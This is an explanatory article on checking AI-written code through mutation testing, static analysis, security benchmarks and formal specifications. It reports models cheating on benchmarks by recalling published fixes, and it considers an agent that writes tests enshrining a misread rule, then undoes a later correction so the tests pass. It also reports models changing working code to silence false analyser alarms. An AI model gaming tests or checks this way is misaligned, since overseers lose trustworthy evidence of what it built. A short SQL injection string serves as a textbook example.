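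Google's approach combines the two methods. Cano and colleagues have agents read the compiler's source code and write fuzzers aimed at the parts that look vulnerable. Other agents check whether each disagreement is a real fault. For instance, the compiler may assume that a sum starts from zero, so a generated program that starts a sum from another number can cause a disagreement without any bug. In such cases an agent corrects the fuzzer instead of the compiler. For a real fault, the agents must also supply a test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards.

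This method and the team's other fuzzing methods have led to fixes for over 142 compiler bugs, and 103 more findings are under review. A maintainer must approve every change, and the agents submit only the most serious ones so that the maintainers can keep up.

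## Mutation testing: measuring whether the tests would notice a fault

Claude's C compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of its test suites but still miscompiled about one in seven Csmith programs. A passing test suite is reassuring only if it would have failed on a faulty program, and mutation testing measures how often it would. A tool plants small faults in the program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each faulty copy. If every test still passes, the suite would probably also miss a real fault of that kind in the same place.

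Mutation testing evaluates a program's tests. It can show that no test checks what a line does, but that line may still be correct.

### A comparison at the boundary

Suppose the expense application approves any expense of at most $50 and sends larger ones to a manager. The suite has two tests, one with an expense of $20 and one with $80. Between them they run every line of the rule, so line coverage is 100%. Mutation testing then works as follows:

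1. A tool makes mutants, each a copy of the program with one small change. It might swap one comparison for another, replace a plus with a minus, or delete a statement.
2. It runs the test suite on each mutant.
3. It counts the mutants on which at least one test fails. The suite has detected these, or "killed" them in the field's jargon, and the rest survive.
4. Someone sets aside the equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program on every input.

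Here are four mutants of the approval rule, with the result that each gives for three expenses:

| Rule for approval | $20 | $80 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: at most $50 | Approved | Manager | Approved |
| Less than $50 | Approved | Manager | Manager |
| At least $50 | Manager | Approved | Approved |
| Always | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Never | Manager | Manager | Manager |

The $20 and $80 tests detect three of the mutants. They miss the "less than $50" mutant, which differs from the original only for an expense of exactly $50. A third test, which expects the application to approve a $50 expense, detects that mutant.

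The mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the suite detects:

mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

None of these four mutants is equivalent, so the third test raises the score from 75% to 100%. The score also depends on which changes the tool makes. If the tool had also changed the limit from $50 to $51, the score would be 80% until someone added a test at $51.

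Coverage can also mislead when tests run code without checking the result. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that copies data into a new buffer and returns the buffer. The tests call the function but never check the buffer's contents. A mutant without the copying line passes all of them, although coverage tools report that line as covered.

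### From a high score to real faults

The argument that a high mutation score means good fault detection assumes that programmers' faults are small, so mutants resemble them, and that tests which detect small faults usually detect larger ones too. Researchers call the second assumption the coupling effect.

Google's data cast some doubt on the idea that faults are small. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had recently fixed. The median fix affected 46.5 lines in three files, whereas a mutant usually changes one line. A fix may include new tests or unrelated cleanup, so the faults themselves may have been smaller. The idea also concerns human programmers who roughly know what they're meant to build, but a coding agent that misreads a request can write a tidy program that does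 the wrong thing throughout.

The size of faults matters less if the coupling effect is strong. In 2014, Just and colleagues looked for it in 357 real faults from Java programs. According to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), they found that 262 of the faults (73%) were coupled to mutants, meaning a test that detects the mutants also detects the fault. Another 32 would have needed stronger or additional kinds of mutant. The remaining 63 (18%) had no such link.

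The Google researchers got a similar figure when they checked whether mutation testing would have given a warning before each bug. They generated mutants in the lines affected by the fix and, for 1,043 of the 1,502 bugs (70%), found at least one that the old tests missed but the tests added with the fix caught. Coverage would have given no warning, because the old tests already ran the faulty code.

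Mutation testing wouldn't necessarily have prevented 70% of the bugs, because a developer who saw the mutant might have ignored it or written a test that detected the mutant but not the bug.

The researchers also inspected 50 of the bugs without a matching mutant. In 27 cases, stronger or additional kinds of mutant might have helped, such as ones that replace one variable with another. But earlier work found that adding such mutants can easily quadruple the total number. The other 23 bugs had no obvious mutant. Some were subtle mistakes in configuration, and others were in a higher-level specification or protocol.

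Language models can make mutants that are closer to real faults. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes SMART, a system that shows a model similar bugs from a collection of 130,000 before it writes a mutant. In an evaluation on 1,991 real Java bugs, tests that exposed the real bug also detected SMART's mutants in 93% of cases, compared with 58% for an earlier method based on language models. This requirement is weaker than Google's, because a mutant can count even if the older tests would also have detected it.

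A good overall score can hide a systematic gap. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests that four language models had written for complex Java functions. The tests that ran successfully tried a missing value in only 35% of the places where one was relevant, an empty input in 39%, and a negative number in 24%. They also rarely checked how the code handles errors. The paper cites a replication study that found mutation scores track the detection of real faults only under restricted conditions. The list of surviving mutants is therefore more useful than the score, because each one points to a line and suggests a test.

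### Mutants that change nothing

Suppose the expense application finds the month's largest amount by scanning the list and updating the maximum whenever an amount is larger. A mutant also updates it when the amount is equal. If the maximum is already $80 and the next expense is $80, the mutant replaces 80 with 80, so the result is the same. No test can detect this change, unlike the earlier change to a comparison in the approval rule, which exposed a missing test.

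No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants are equivalent. At 39%, a perfect test suite would score 61% if nobody removed the equivalent mutants. Developers could also waste hours trying to write tests that detect them.

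Shu and colleagues tested 13 language models on 4,390 pairs of programs and mutants in Java and C. Models fine-tuned on labelled pairs were the most accurate and took less than a twentieth of a second to judge a new pair. Models that only received instructions in a prompt did worse.

The language-model methods beat conventional machine-learning classifiers on F1 score by an average of 19% in Java and 7% in C. This score falls when a method misses equivalent mutants or labels other mutants as equivalent. All the pairs came from 37 programs, so the methods may do worse on unfamiliar code.

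### Running time and developers' attention

Running a full 30-second test suite on each of 1,000 mutants takes more than eight hours. Google has about two billion lines of code and runs over 500 million tests a day, so it doesn't try to calculate a mutation score for all its code.

Petrović and colleagues mutate only lines that a developer has just changed and that at least one test runs. Their system makes one mutant per line and runs only the tests that cover that line. One mutant is usually enough, because they found that tests mostly either catch all the mutants on a line or miss them all. Surviving mutants appear as comments in code review, with a limit of about seven per file.

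Saving developers' attention was harder than saving computing time. Developers initially judged 85% of the mutants they saw to be unproductive. For example, one kind of mutant changes a list's initial capacity from 64 to 16. A test could detect this, but it would check an implementation detail and fail needlessly whenever someone adjusted the capacity. The team used developers' feedback to write more than a hundred rules for code that the system should not mutate, such as logging statements. The share of productive mutants rose from 15% to 89%.

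Seeing mutants seems to have improved developers' testing. In data on almost 15 million mutants, the more often a file's developers had seen mutants, the more tests they changed along with the code. Later mutants in the same file were less likely to survive. Testing did not increase in this way for files where developers saw only coverage reports. The projects had chosen to use mutation testing, so their developers may have been more willing than others to improve their tests.

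### Tests aimed at one concern

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH that makes only a few mutants, all related to a concern described in ordinary language. Meta used it for privacy. A language model receives a past privacy fault, a piece of code and its existing tests, and writes a version of the code with a similar fault. ACH discards the mutant if it doesn't compile or if the existing tests detect it. The model then judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original and, if not, writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant. ACH runs the test on both versions to confirm this.

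Engineers review the tests, not the mutants, so an equivalent mutant wastes computing time but none of their attention.

In late 2024, Meta ran ACH on 10,795 classes from its Android apps. ACH produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests, and classified 4,660 of them as real changes in behaviour. It then generated 571 tests, each of which detected a mutant that the existing tests had missed. Of these tests, 277 (49%) covered no new lines, so a tool that keeps only tests that increase coverage would have discarded them.

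One such tool, Meta's earlier TestGen-LLM, produced tests for 32% of the classes, compared with 5% for ACH. But its tests detected only about 2.4% of the privacy mutants, compared with 15% for ACH. The comparison favours ACH because it wrote its tests to catch those mutants. Still, the result shows that a tool can add tests to many classes and leave nearly all of these faults undetected.

WhatsApp and Messenger engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. They judged only 36% to be possibly or definitely relevant to privacy, and accepted many of the others because they covered new code or a tricky corner case. They accepted 90% of the tests for Messenger and 56% for WhatsApp, a difference that Foster and colleagues think may reflect different team cultures. These rates measure how many tests engineers thought were worth keeping, not how many later caught a real fault.

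Foster and colleagues also checked 381 mutants by hand to see how well the model recognised equivalent ones. Of the mutants it labelled equivalent or unsure, 79% were equivalent, but it found only 47% of all the equivalent mutants. In 93 of the 381, the model that wrote the mutant had added only a comment, such as one describing a bug it hadn't introduced. These comments could mislead the model that judged equivalence.

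Removing the added comments and discarding exact copies of the original raised the two figures to 95% and 96%. Foster and colleagues don't take this as proof that the model is good at judging equivalence, because most of the mutants were obviously different or obviously the same.

### Showing survivors to an agent

If a coding agent writes the tests, it can also look at the surviving mutants and add tests for them. Otterson (2026) measured how much this helps in a pre-registered study, *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

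In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote five test suites for each of four Python modules. Otterson froze each suite and recorded which mutants it missed. A model acting as a critic then received those mutants and had up to four rounds to add tests that detect them. Every comparison started from the same frozen suite, so an unusually good first draft could not explain the result.

With Claude Sonnet 5 as the critic, the added tests detected an average of 78% of the surviving mutants, with a 95% interval from 59% to 94%. The figure ranged from 50% for one module, where the remaining mutants involved numerical tolerances, to 99% for another. Model fees were 2.4 cents per additional mutant detected. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as the critic, they were 0.4 cents, and the tests detected 523 additional mutants, compared with 457 for Claude Sonnet 5.

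These prices are very low, but they are for detecting mutants, and the study didn't measure how many real faults the tests would catch. Two of the four modules came from Otterson's own projects and the other two from popular open-source packages, so the experiment is better evidence about AI-written tests than about AI-written code. The paper discloses that an AI assistant drafted it and says that every claim was checked against the recorded data.

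In an earlier experiment, a 16,000-token limit on Claude's replies made the OpenAI critic seem far better. The experiment's software cut off Claude's long replies, and the analysis counted them as detecting nothing. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two critics were equally good, was 9.5 × 10^−66. After Otterson corrected the error and repeated the affected runs where possible, the p-value was 0.0625, above the planned threshold of 0.05.

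No automatic check caught the problem, which emerged only when a reviewer of the finished analysis asked why those rounds kept failing. Two other faults had spoiled earlier runs. One recorded a crash as if every mutant had survived, and the other stopped the software from collecting newly written tests. Otterson added a check that new tests run, using a fault they must detect. Anyone who has an agent set up mutation testing should do the same, since a score of zero may mean only that the tests never ran.

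Truncation happened three more times in the main experiment, despite a higher limit. The software now detected it, but one run affected by truncation still accounts for 39 of the 66 mutants by which the OpenAI critic was ahead. It's therefore unclear how much a critic from a different company helps.

### Mutants that are harder to detect

Rule-based tools make many mutants that any reasonable test would detect. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by showing the model the existing tests and asking for a subtle bug that those tests would miss. They call such mutants test-aware.

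They used 542 small Python problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each problem has a few basic tests, which the model saw, and a much larger set that it didn't see. A mutant was successful if it passed all the basic tests but failed at least one of the others. The table compares the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a rule-based tool called mutmut:

| Method | Successful mutants, HumanEval | Successful mutants, MBPP |
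|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the tests | 88% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the tests | 12% | 23% |
| mutmut | 4% | 6% |

Mutmut generates each mutant much faster than the language models do, but so few of its mutants are successful that it can take longer to produce a successful one. On HumanEval it needed 54 seconds per successful mutant, compared with 37 seconds for GPT 5.1 Codex Mini with the tests. However, the models cost money to run.

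Another 65 of Gemini's test-aware mutants passed the larger set of tests. One of the researchers inspected them and found that only nine were equivalent. Seven relied on ambiguous problem descriptions, and the other 49 were real bugs. But these problems are tiny, and each came with a correct solution. In a large application, a model would have more trouble working out what hundreds of tests leave unchecked.

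*Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis, 2026) changes the description of the program instead of its code. The tool hides one word of the description, one language model fills the gap, and another writes a program from the new description. In the expense application, "add up this month's expenses" might become "add up last month's expenses". The resulting program has the kind of fault that comes from misunderstanding a request. Swapping operators in the code rarely produces faults of this kind.

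They tested this on 29 small programs. After they removed redundant mutants, tests that detected the conventional mutants could not detect more than 23% of the intent-based ones. GPT-3.5, a model several years old, wrote the programs, and some of the faults were probably its own mistakes. A newer model would make fewer mistakes but could follow the altered descriptions more closely.

### Tests that enshrine the code

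Suppose the company's policy was to approve expenses under $50, and the agent misread this as "at most $50". The mutant with "less than $50" is then the correct program. When it survives the first two tests, an agent told to detect every mutant will add a test that passes only if the application approves a $50 expense. The mutation score rises to 100%, but the suite now enforces the wrong rule. If someone later corrects the rule, that test will fail, and an agent might undo the correction to make it pass again.

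This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to inflate the score, because mutation testing takes the current program as the standard and measures whether tests can distinguish it from altered copies. Petrović and colleagues make the same point about the bugs at Google that had no matching mutant. Mutation testing can help assess whether a program implements an algorithm correctly, but not whether the algorithm is the right one.

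ACH has this limit by design. Its prompt describes the existing code as correct, and ACH keeps only tests that pass on that code. This makes sense for Meta, which wants to stop later changes from breaking software that already works, but less sense for a program that an agent has just finished and nobody has checked.

Otterson's system likewise removes any test that fails on the unaltered module. It removed 19 in the first experiment, on the assumption that the tests were wrong. Most of them probably were, since Shi and colleagues also found many incorrect expectations in model-written tests. But a test that exposed a real bug in the module would also fail, and the system would remove it too. It would be safer to show these tests to a person, or have an agent compare each one with the original request before deleting it.

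The expected result in a test needs to come from something other than the code, such as the request, a policy document or a person who knows what the program is for. A surviving mutant can show what to ask. For example, the manager who wrote the expense policy may never read the code or tests, but could easily say whether the application should approve an expense of exactly $50.

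## Static analysis and the security flaws it misses

A fuzzer or test suite checks a program only on the inputs it runs. Static analysis examines the code without running it, so it needs no inputs and can cover lines that no test has reached. Many analysers take seconds and already run inside code editors and review systems. They are good at finding dangerous code, but many security flaws are missing checks.

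### How an analyser judges code

The simplest analysers look for patterns. Bandit, a tool for Python, turns a program into a tree of statements and expressions and searches the tree for known dangers, such as a call to `eval`, which runs text as code. Semgrep does much the same for many languages, with rules that resemble the code they match.

Other analysers follow data through the program. Taint tracking marks every value that comes from an untrusted source, such as a form on a web page. It reports any marked value that reaches a sensitive operation, called a sink, without first passing through a step that makes it safe. CodeQL stores the code in a database so that it can follow values from one function to another.

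A third approach covers every possible run at once by replacing exact values with ranges. Suppose the expense application divides a bill by a number that is 2 for shared bills and 1 for all others. The analyser records the range 1 to 2, which excludes zero, so it has shown that this line never divides by zero. Another line divides by a number that is 1 for purchases and −1 for refunds. The range −1 to 1 includes zero, so the analyser raises an alarm, although the number is never zero. This is called over-approximation, because the ranges cover every possible run and some impossible ones.

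### A flaw with a pattern and a flaw without one

Suppose the expense application has a search box and builds its database query by joining pieces of text:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM expenses WHERE owner = 7 AND description = '" + text + "'"
database.execute(query)
```

If user 7 types `taxi`, the database returns that user's taxi expenses. But an apostrophe in the search text ends the quotation early, and the database treats whatever follows as part of the command. Someone who types `' OR 'a' = 'a` makes the condition true for every row, so the page lists everybody's expenses. This is called SQL injection, after the query language.

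A pattern rule can flag any query built by joining text. Taint tracking can also report the path the text takes from the search box to the database call. The fix is to pass the search text to the database separately from the query, so that the database treats it only as data.

The pattern rule would also flag a harmless query joined from two fixed pieces of text, and it might miss one assembled in a different file. Taint tracking can avoid both mistakes, but it needs a correct list of sources and sinks. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even mature taint trackers raise false alarms and miss flaws, because a fixed list doesn't suit every kind of application.

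The expense application's other fault is harder for static analysis to detect. The application reads an account number from the page's address, fetches that account's expenses with a safe query, and displays them without checking the account number against the person who has logged in. Every line is correct, and the same code would be fine on a page meant for everyone. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, list missing authorisation, missing input checks and passwords stored without a random salt among the flaws that often leave no pattern for a rule to match.

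Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices, once had a flaw of this kind. According to Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, it served its error log as a plain static file, which bypassed the login check. Anyone on the network could read the log and any sensitive data in it. Serving a static file is normal for an icon or a stylesheet, so a general rule against it would be useless.

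An analyser could find such flaws if a developer wrote a rule that every page outside a short list must check the login. As with a property test, somebody has to know the policy and write it down.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, implies that no analyser can catch every violation without raising false alarms or failing to finish on some programs. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, rather than how it is written. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

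The argument works by contradiction. Suppose a perfect analyser could decide whether any program ever displays another person's expenses. Take an arbitrary program M that displays nothing, and write a new program that first runs M and then displays somebody else's expenses. The new program breaks the rule exactly when M finishes, so the analyser could be used to decide whether M finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so the perfect analyser can't exist.

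Real computers have finite memory, so a tool could in principle try every state, but even one kilobyte has 2^8192 possible states, which is too many to try in practice.

Each kind of tool therefore gives something up:

| Kind of tool | Misses violations | Raises false alarms | Always finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taint tracking with fixed lists | Yes | Yes | Usually |
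| Over-approximation of all runs | No, if it models the language correctly | Yes | Yes, if designed to |
| Exact exploration of every path | Not if it finishes | Few | No |

Pattern rules give up two of the three to gain speed and easy setup. The theorem allows a tool to be right about any particular program. It doesn't establish how often a practical tool will be wrong, so that has to be measured.

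### Detection and false alarms

In 2018, Habib and Pradel's *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* tested three Java analysers on 594 known bugs from 15 projects. Together the analysers found 27, or 4.5%. The 594 bugs were of all kinds, and detecting many of them would have required knowing what the program was for. In 2022, Lipp and colleagues tested C analysers on 192 known vulnerabilities. The analysers missed between 47% and 80% of them. Combining several analysers reduced the share missed to between 30% and 69%, but increased the share of functions flagged by 15 percentage points.

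Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on Python programs written by language models. They used three benchmarks. SecEvalPlus has security tests for each task, BaxBench attacks running web servers with real exploits, and RiskyPy consists of tasks whose solutions tend to set off analysers. On RiskyPy, a language model judged whether each program was secure. The table covers only working programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash:

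| | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | RiskyPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that were insecure | 62.0% | 41.0% | 45.5% |
| Programs flagged | 3.5% | 34.3% | 89.6% |
| Insecure programs that were flagged | 4.2% | 32.4% | 93.8% |
| Flagged programs that were insecure | 75.0% | 38.6% | 47.6% |

The analysers flagged nearly every program on RiskyPy, so the 93.8% is less impressive than it looks. On BaxBench, a flagged application was slightly less likely to be exploitable than the average one, so a developer would have learned nothing from the flag. The flags were more informative on SecEvalPlus, but the analysers raised very few.

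Rahman and colleagues used a much larger sample of 38,774 working programs, 14,495 of them insecure. Four analysers reported the relevant type of weakness in 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones. At those rates, about 43% of the flagged programs would be insecure, compared with 37% of all programs. These figures leave out alarms about other types of weakness, which a developer would also see.

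Both studies used free, fast analysers that rely mainly on patterns. Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge that more precise data-flow analysis could change their results. But they also cite work in which CodeQL's results on model-written code often differed from experts' judgments.

### When the warning arrives

Static analysis only helps if developers act on its warnings. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two ways of delivering warnings from the company's analyser, Infer. At first, Infer ran overnight and produced a list of issues, and developers fixed almost none of them. When it posted its warnings as comments during code review, developers fixed over 70%, although the analysis and its false alarm rate were the same.

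This was a before-and-after comparison at a single company, but the difference is very large and easy to explain. During review, the author still remembers the code and expects to change it. An overnight list interrupts other work, and somebody first has to assign each item.

### Warnings during generation

A language model can receive a warning even earlier, while it is still writing the program. Lunghi and colleagues tested this with a method they call Steering:

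1. Semgrep checks the code each time the model completes a line.
2. If Semgrep raises an alarm, the software stops the model and deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
3. The software adds the alarm to the prompt with a recommended fix, and tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.
4. The model continues from the line before the deletion. This can happen up to five times per program.

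They compared Steering with several alternatives, including FDSP, which repeatedly repairs a finished program using Bandit's report, and Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own program without an analyser. DeepSeek had the following results on RiskyPy, the benchmark that favours analysers most:

| Method | Working | Working and secure | Output tokens compared with no guidance |
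|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 52.5% | 1 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 1.7 times |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 66.2% | 9.8 times |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 63.5% | 18.3 times |

Self-Refine used no analyser and did almost as well as Steering, so Steering's main advantage here is that it uses fewer tokens. Its time saving is smaller, because running Semgrep after every line made it 9.6 times slower than working without guidance.

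The other two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, did not improve significantly on any benchmark with any method. What mattered was whether the model could carry out the repair. The next table shows the effect of Steering for five of Semgrep's rules. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which Steering made an insecure program secure, minus the percentage in which it broke a working program:

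| What the rule flags | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsafe parser for XML files | +28 | +3 | −6 |
| Running text as code with `eval` | +64 | −33 | −32 |
| Loading saved objects with `pickle` | +42 | −21 | −50 (six cases) |
| Passing a command to the system shell | −2 | −4 | −28 |
| Accepting network connections from outside | −23 | −16 | −26 |

Replacing the XML parser takes one local change because a safer parser with the same functions exists. Removing `eval` from a calculator requires writing code to interpret arithmetic, and the Qwen models often deleted the flagged call without producing a working replacement.

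The last Semgrep rule raised a false alarm. It flags servers that accept connections from outside their container, which BaxBench requires. The models were prompted to put the task first, but they still removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the program written without guidance had worked.

A server without that setting starts normally, but nobody outside can reach it, including attackers. The share of DeepSeek's applications that an exploit broke into therefore fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. The share that both worked and were secure also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%, so counting only alarms and successful attacks would have made the results look better when they were worse.

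Developers who ignore false alarms leave working code alone, but Lunghi and colleagues found that models tend to change it to satisfy the alarm, a mistake they call overcompliance. However, when Semgrep flagged fetching web addresses supplied by the user, which many tasks required, DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of cases. The researchers recommend removing alarms that conflict with the task before the model sees them, and suggest letting the model justify flagged code instead of changing it.

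Using the same analyser to guide models and to grade their programs makes the guidance look much better than it is. On RiskyPy, four methods that used an analyser each significantly increased the share of working programs without alarms for all three models. A separate judgement of security confirmed only two of these 12 improvements.

The study covers single Python files and small or medium-sized models without an agent's tools. An agent that can run the server and try to connect might notice that the analyser's advice had broken it. RiskyPy's security scores are also uncertain, because two experts who labelled 50 of its programs agreed on only 66% of them.

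### Attacking the finished program

Security benchmarks that run attacks can detect flaws the analyser misses, at least for the attacks they include. BaxBench gives a model the specification of a web application's server side, runs functional tests on the result, and then tries exploits against it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) used this benchmark to test a coding agent with two Python frameworks. Of the 47 applications that worked, 34 were secure. When the instructions included security advice written to match the exploits, 35 of 40 working applications were secure. These samples are small, and ordinary users could not match their advice to the exploits in this way.

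The choice of framework may affect an application's security as much as the choice of agent. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two agents build the same web application, ran 33 exploit tests on the results, and concluded that the overall scores mostly reflected the framework.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks that each ask an agent to add a feature to an existing project. Human programmers had once implemented each feature with a vulnerability, which they later fixed. The request describes only the feature, and the agent can't see the security tests.

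In one task, an agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular web framework. Its version returned immediately if an account had no usable password. The correct version does extra work in that case so that every check takes about the same time. Without the delay, an attacker can work out which usernames exist by timing the replies, though a user trying out the login page wouldn't notice the difference.

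Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, cover more languages and larger pieces of code. They took 150 real vulnerabilities and made three tasks from each, in which the agent had to write the affected functions, the whole file, or a large part of the project. Hidden tests check the features and then replay an attack against the running program. The benchmark, LSCBench, was much harder on security than on function:

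| Benchmark and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| SusVibes, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| SusVibes, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 28% |
| LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol with a security reminder | 87.6% | 46.2% | 53% |

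The September figures come from Endor Labs, a software security company that runs its own SusVibes leaderboard. Compagna reported the Fable result there. Four days later, Compagna (2026) added the Astra result and gave a slightly lower score for Fable, 36.9%. In April, the best security score in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* had been 24%. The progress is real but hard to measure exactly, because the scoring has changed since then.

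Models may remember the published fixes. Compagna counts a solution as cheating if the agent recalled the known fix or found it in the project's history or online. Claude Opus 5 scored 46.4% on security with memorised solutions included and 32.4% with them excluded. Fable 5.1 lost only four points, so which model ranks higher depends on whether memorised solutions are included.

SusVibes and LSCBench consist of tasks that people have already got wrong, and LSCBench favours complicated repairs, so these figures are not estimates of how much agent-written code is insecure. On 80 shorter tasks, Rahman and colleagues found that only 6% of the working programs from Claude Opus 5 and 8% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol were insecure. The benchmarks do show that a passing functional test is weak evidence of security on tasks where security is difficult.

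### Policies that nobody stated

The pattern of failures on LSCBench resembles the analysers' weaknesses. Averaged over six models, the share of solutions that were both working and secure was 34% for memory safety, 24% for injection, 18% for access control and under 1% for information exposure, in which a program reveals data it should withhold. Fuzzers with sanitizers can also test memory safety by running the code. A careful programmer checks the length of a buffer out of habit, but deciding which data a page may reveal requires knowing who will use the page.

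One of the models, Kimi-K3, had to rebuild a Java service that imports archives of YAML files, a common format for settings. It wrote 207 lines and its own test, which it extended from 27 to 33 checks after finding a mistake in how the service handled damaged archives. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi-K3 had used the default YAML reader, which lets the uploaded file choose what kinds of object the program creates. Two other models used the restricted reader and passed all the tests.

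More work of this sort didn't help much. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest steps and had the best security score, while three models that used about twice as many scored lower. Reminding the models about security helped more. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities", the security scores of three of the four models rose by 15 to 22 percentage points, with little change in how often their code worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. Scores on information exposure stayed near the bottom for all four models, so a user with private data should say who may see it.

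The earlier SusVibes experiments were less encouraging. Telling Claude 4 Sonnet the exact type of weakness to avoid raised its security score only from 11.8% to 15.1%. However, the baseline prompt already included a general security reminder, and the model was over a year older than those in LSCBench.

Using several models may also help. The best of the six models tested on LSCBench produced working and secure code for 25% of the tasks, but 44% of the tasks had such a solution from at least one model. Developers would have difficulty knowing which solution to keep, since the security tests don't exist in ordinary development.

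### Models that look for vulnerabilities

When a model writes an insecure program, asking it for another version usually doesn't help. Rahman and colleagues found that for 86% of insecure programs, every other working version from the same model was also insecure. But a capable model can often recognise a flaw in finished code, even one it would have introduced itself.

The tool SPLASH has a model read a finished program twice, once as a security reviewer and once as a style reviewer. Each time, SPLASH measures how likely the model is to copy the program unchanged, piece by piece. A line is suspect if the model is much less likely to copy it as a security reviewer than as a style reviewer. This can work for missing checks, because the model would have inserted the check just before the line when reading as a security reviewer.

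When a model had produced both secure and insecure versions of a program, SPLASH picked a secure one 74% of the time, compared with 54% for a random choice. It handles 1,000 programs in about half an hour on one graphics card. On a smaller sample, the researchers compared how many insecure programs each method caught if it was allowed to flag 12% of the secure ones:

| Method | Insecure programs caught |
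|---|---|
| Static analysers | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge | 21% |
| SPLASH | 32% |
| SPLASH with static analysers | 37% |

The judge cost $7.30 per 1,000 programs. Even the best combination missed nearly two-thirds of the insecure programs. SPLASH also ranked the vulnerable line first in 58% of the insecure programs tested. But the researchers used static analysers to help identify that line in most of these programs, so the result is weak evidence of how well SPLASH locates flaws that analysers can't find.

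Models have also found flaws in software that people have tested for years. Ong and Vikati describe Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which Claude Mythos Preview found previously unknown vulnerabilities in decades-old code. A list of discoveries doesn't include the number of wrong reports, which determines how much work the method creates. Lebar, for example, had checked only a small part of his agents' reports about LLVM.

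Reviewing AI-generated patches can easily cost more than generating them. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, calculates that Fable 5.1 produced secure patches on the Endor Labs leaderboard for about $10 each. Nobody could tell which patches were secure without reading them all, and reviewing the whole run would have cost about $7,800, nearly 12 times the $672 spent on running the model. Endor Labs sells security tools, so it has an interest in high estimates of the review burden, but even a quarter of the $7,800 would be more than the model cost.

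Newer tools try to reduce this work by testing their own reports. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes some that crash the program in a sandbox, and others that use a static analyser to find suspicious code for a model to examine. Some have a second agent try to disprove each finding. For the flaw in the expense application, an agent could create two accounts, log in to the first, and request the second's page. If the second account's expenses appear, a reviewer can confirm the report in a minute without reading the code.

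## Formal specifications and proof: every input, but only the stated property

An agent that logs in to one account and requests another account's page tests the expense application on a single pair of users. A formal proof could cover every pair, because it is derived from the code itself rather than from example runs. The proof needs a formal specification, which is a statement in machine-checkable logic of what the program must do, and it establishes only that the program satisfies that statement.

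A function's specification usually has a precondition, which states what must be true when the function starts (for example, that a divisor isn't zero), and a postcondition, which states what must be true when it finishes. The proof shows that the postcondition follows whenever the precondition holds. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) explains that programmers who use Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, write both conditions next to the code. Verus checks them before the program runs and leaves them out of the finished program, so they don't slow it down.

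### A specification for sorting

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a first attempt at specifying a sorting function might look like this:

```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
```

The word `ensures` introduces a postcondition, which here is that no number in the output is larger than any number after it. There is no precondition, so the function has to satisfy the postcondition for every list of whole numbers.

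This specification is vacuous, meaning that a useless program can satisfy it. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, just as it passes the matching property test, so the verifier would certify that function for every possible input even though it discards the data.

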